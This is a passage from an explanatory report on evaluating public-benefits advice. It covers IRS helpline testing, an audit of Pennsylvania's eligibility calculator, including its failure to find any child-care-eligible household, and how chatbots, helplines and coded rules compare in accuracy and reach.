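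The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects US federal taxes, has long evaluated the phone help it gives tens of millions of people. Early evaluations included calls from "mystery shoppers", testers with prepared questions. These calls are easier to mark because the evaluators know the correct answers in advance. The drawback, according to Daw and colleagues, is that the questions are artificial. The simulated claimants in Vals AI's SNAP test have the same weakness.

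Ho and colleagues use the IRS as evidence that large agencies can evaluate this kind of service, even when it is partly automated. The helpline gradually added automated assistance, so the evaluation covered people and software working together. Evaluating both together is closer to how an agency would use a chatbot than testing the model alone.

SNAP reviewers examine case files, which won't necessarily show what a caller heard on the phone. A state could have a low payment error rate even if its call handlers tell eligible people not to bother applying.

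### A calculator that turned every family down

Online eligibility calculators ask a fixed set of questions and apply rules written as code. Some are very short. Massachusetts advertised one as giving a SNAP prediction in ten seconds.

Escher and Banovic tested Pennsylvania's "Do I Qualify?" tool in September 2019 (*Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology*, 2020). They created 68,983 realistic households, mainly from census data, and used a program to enter each one into the tool. A researcher trained in law and computer science separately turned the state and federal rules into code. The team then compared the tool's results with the code's and looked for patterns in the disagreements.

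| Benefit | Eligible according to the tool | Eligible according to the researchers' code | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidised child care | 0 | 3,198 to 4,641 | Turned down every household |
| School meals | 4,230 | 3,310 | Accepted 939 households that did not qualify |
| SNAP | 21,071 | 21,568 to 26,945 | Counted earnings of children at school |

The ranges reflect facts that the tool didn't collect, such as some of the expenses that SNAP deducts from income. The tool missed at least 497 eligible SNAP households, or about 2.3%. Its most serious fault, which an average across the benefits would hide, was that it missed every household eligible for child care assistance.

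For school meals, by contrast, the tool accepted families whose income was too high, including a family of five with an income of $828,500 when the limit was $55,815. It also failed to identify some grandparents who could get cash assistance for the grandchildren they were raising, and directed people over 65 to the health insurance marketplace instead of Medicare.

The researchers' code could contain mistakes too, though they confirmed several of the errors by entering households by hand. Their test households represent Pennsylvania's population rather than the people who use the tool, so the percentages aren't error rates for users. The state may have corrected the tool since 2019.

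Official text was also a problem here. The state's cash assistance manual still described a programme that had ended on 1 August 2019, so a calculator that correctly implemented the manual would have included a benefit nobody could get.

### Why coded rules fail differently

One household in the Pennsylvania test had two parents with a combined income of $39,000, a 16-year-old who earned $5,000 and an 11-year-old. The SNAP income limit for four people was $41,200. The rules exclude the earnings of a child who is at school and lives with a parent, so the family was under the limit. The tool apparently included the teenager's earnings, got a total of $44,000 and found the family ineligible.

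Every family in that position would get the same wrong answer each time they tried, but this consistency also makes the fault easier to find. When a researcher changed the teenager's income to zero, the result switched to eligible, which revealed the cause. Correcting that rule in the code should fix the answer for everyone.

A language model is less predictable. It might ignore the teenager's wages for one parent and count them for another who describes the family differently. New York City's business chatbot gave both right and wrong answers to the same question about housing vouchers. If changing one fact changes a model's answer, a tester has to repeat both versions several times to rule out chance. Correcting one answer doesn't guarantee that the model will answer a reworded question correctly.

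Calculators are limited to the facts their forms ask for. Pennsylvania's tool did not ask about foster children, who qualify for free school meals whatever the family's income, so it missed 16 households with foster children. It also didn't explain that a SNAP household means people who buy and prepare food together. Two families who share a house but buy and cook separately might enter everyone and be told they don't qualify, when one of them could qualify on its own. A chatbot can explain the definition and take a foster child into account if the user mentions one, but it may not ask.

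Like the designers of the Missouri legal aid tool, Escher and Banovic favour accepting doubtful cases. When a form leaves out a fact, they would have the tool accept everyone who could qualify. This would help foster families, but it does not justify accepting a household with an income of $828,500, since the tool's questions already covered income.

### Using a language model with coded rules

Combining a language model with a calculator can make up for some of the weaknesses of each. In Toles and colleagues' system for New York City benefits, the language model collects the facts and ordinary code applies the rules. The result will still be wrong if the model records a teenager's wages as the parents'.

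Coded rules can also check an explanation after someone has written it. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, used a language model to turn California's SNAP rules into logical statements. A solver, a program that tests whether a set of statements can all be true at once, then compared the rules with the reasons counties gave for their decisions. If the two conflict, the solver identifies the rule responsible.

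The study applied the method to 50 appeal cases involving income, residence, citizenship, savings and other resources, or student status. It found legal faults even in explanations that looked complete. A failed check means the stated reason doesn't justify the decision, though the decision may still be right. Appeals are disputed cases, so they can't show how common faulty explanations are overall.

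A developer could run a similar check on a chatbot's answer before the user sees it. For example, if the check's code included the £100,000 income limit for Tax-Free Childcare, it could block a claim that there is no limit.

A language model may misread a rule while turning it into code, and the mistake would then affect everyone, as the child care fault did in Pennsylvania. A benefits lawyer should review the code, and the developer should run thousands of test households through it before release. Escher and Banovic recommend repeating such tests when the rules change, especially after the annual update to the federal poverty guidelines.

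### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test would put the same questions to a chatbot, a helpline and, where its input form can take them, a calculator. Ideally, the questions would come from real callers and leave out whatever facts the callers left out. Helpline staff should have their usual manuals, and the chatbot should have no more time to reply than in normal use. Experts would then mark every answer against the same checklist, without knowing which source it came from.

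The test also has to count people who get no answer. These include helpline callers who hang up or never get through, people who can't get online to use a chatbot or whose questions it refuses, and people who abandon a calculator's form. A helpline that answers half its calls, and is right in 95% of those, gives a correct answer to 47.5% of callers.

Suppose 100 people qualify for a benefit. As in the earlier example about declining, 80% of those told "yes" apply, and none of those told "no" do. The table shows how the total number of applicants changes with how many people would apply without any answer.

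| Help available | Half apply without an answer | One in five apply without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser who answers everyone and is right 95% of the time | 76 | 76 |
| Helpline that answers half of callers and is right 95% of the time | 63 | 48 |
| Chatbot that answers everyone and is right 75% of the time | 60 | 60 |
| No advice | 50 | 20 |

The chatbot does better than no advice and worse than the adviser in both columns. It does slightly worse than the congested helpline if people tend to apply anyway, and clearly better if they don't. These figures are invented, and they leave out people who don't qualify and people who use a chatbot and then phone. The 75% is the share of people who get the right verdict, not a checklist score.

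The least certain part of the comparison is how people behave when they get a wrong answer or none. Escher and Banovic raised the same problem about calculators. If people apply despite a wrong "no", the errors may not matter much, but if they give up, they may be better off without the tool.
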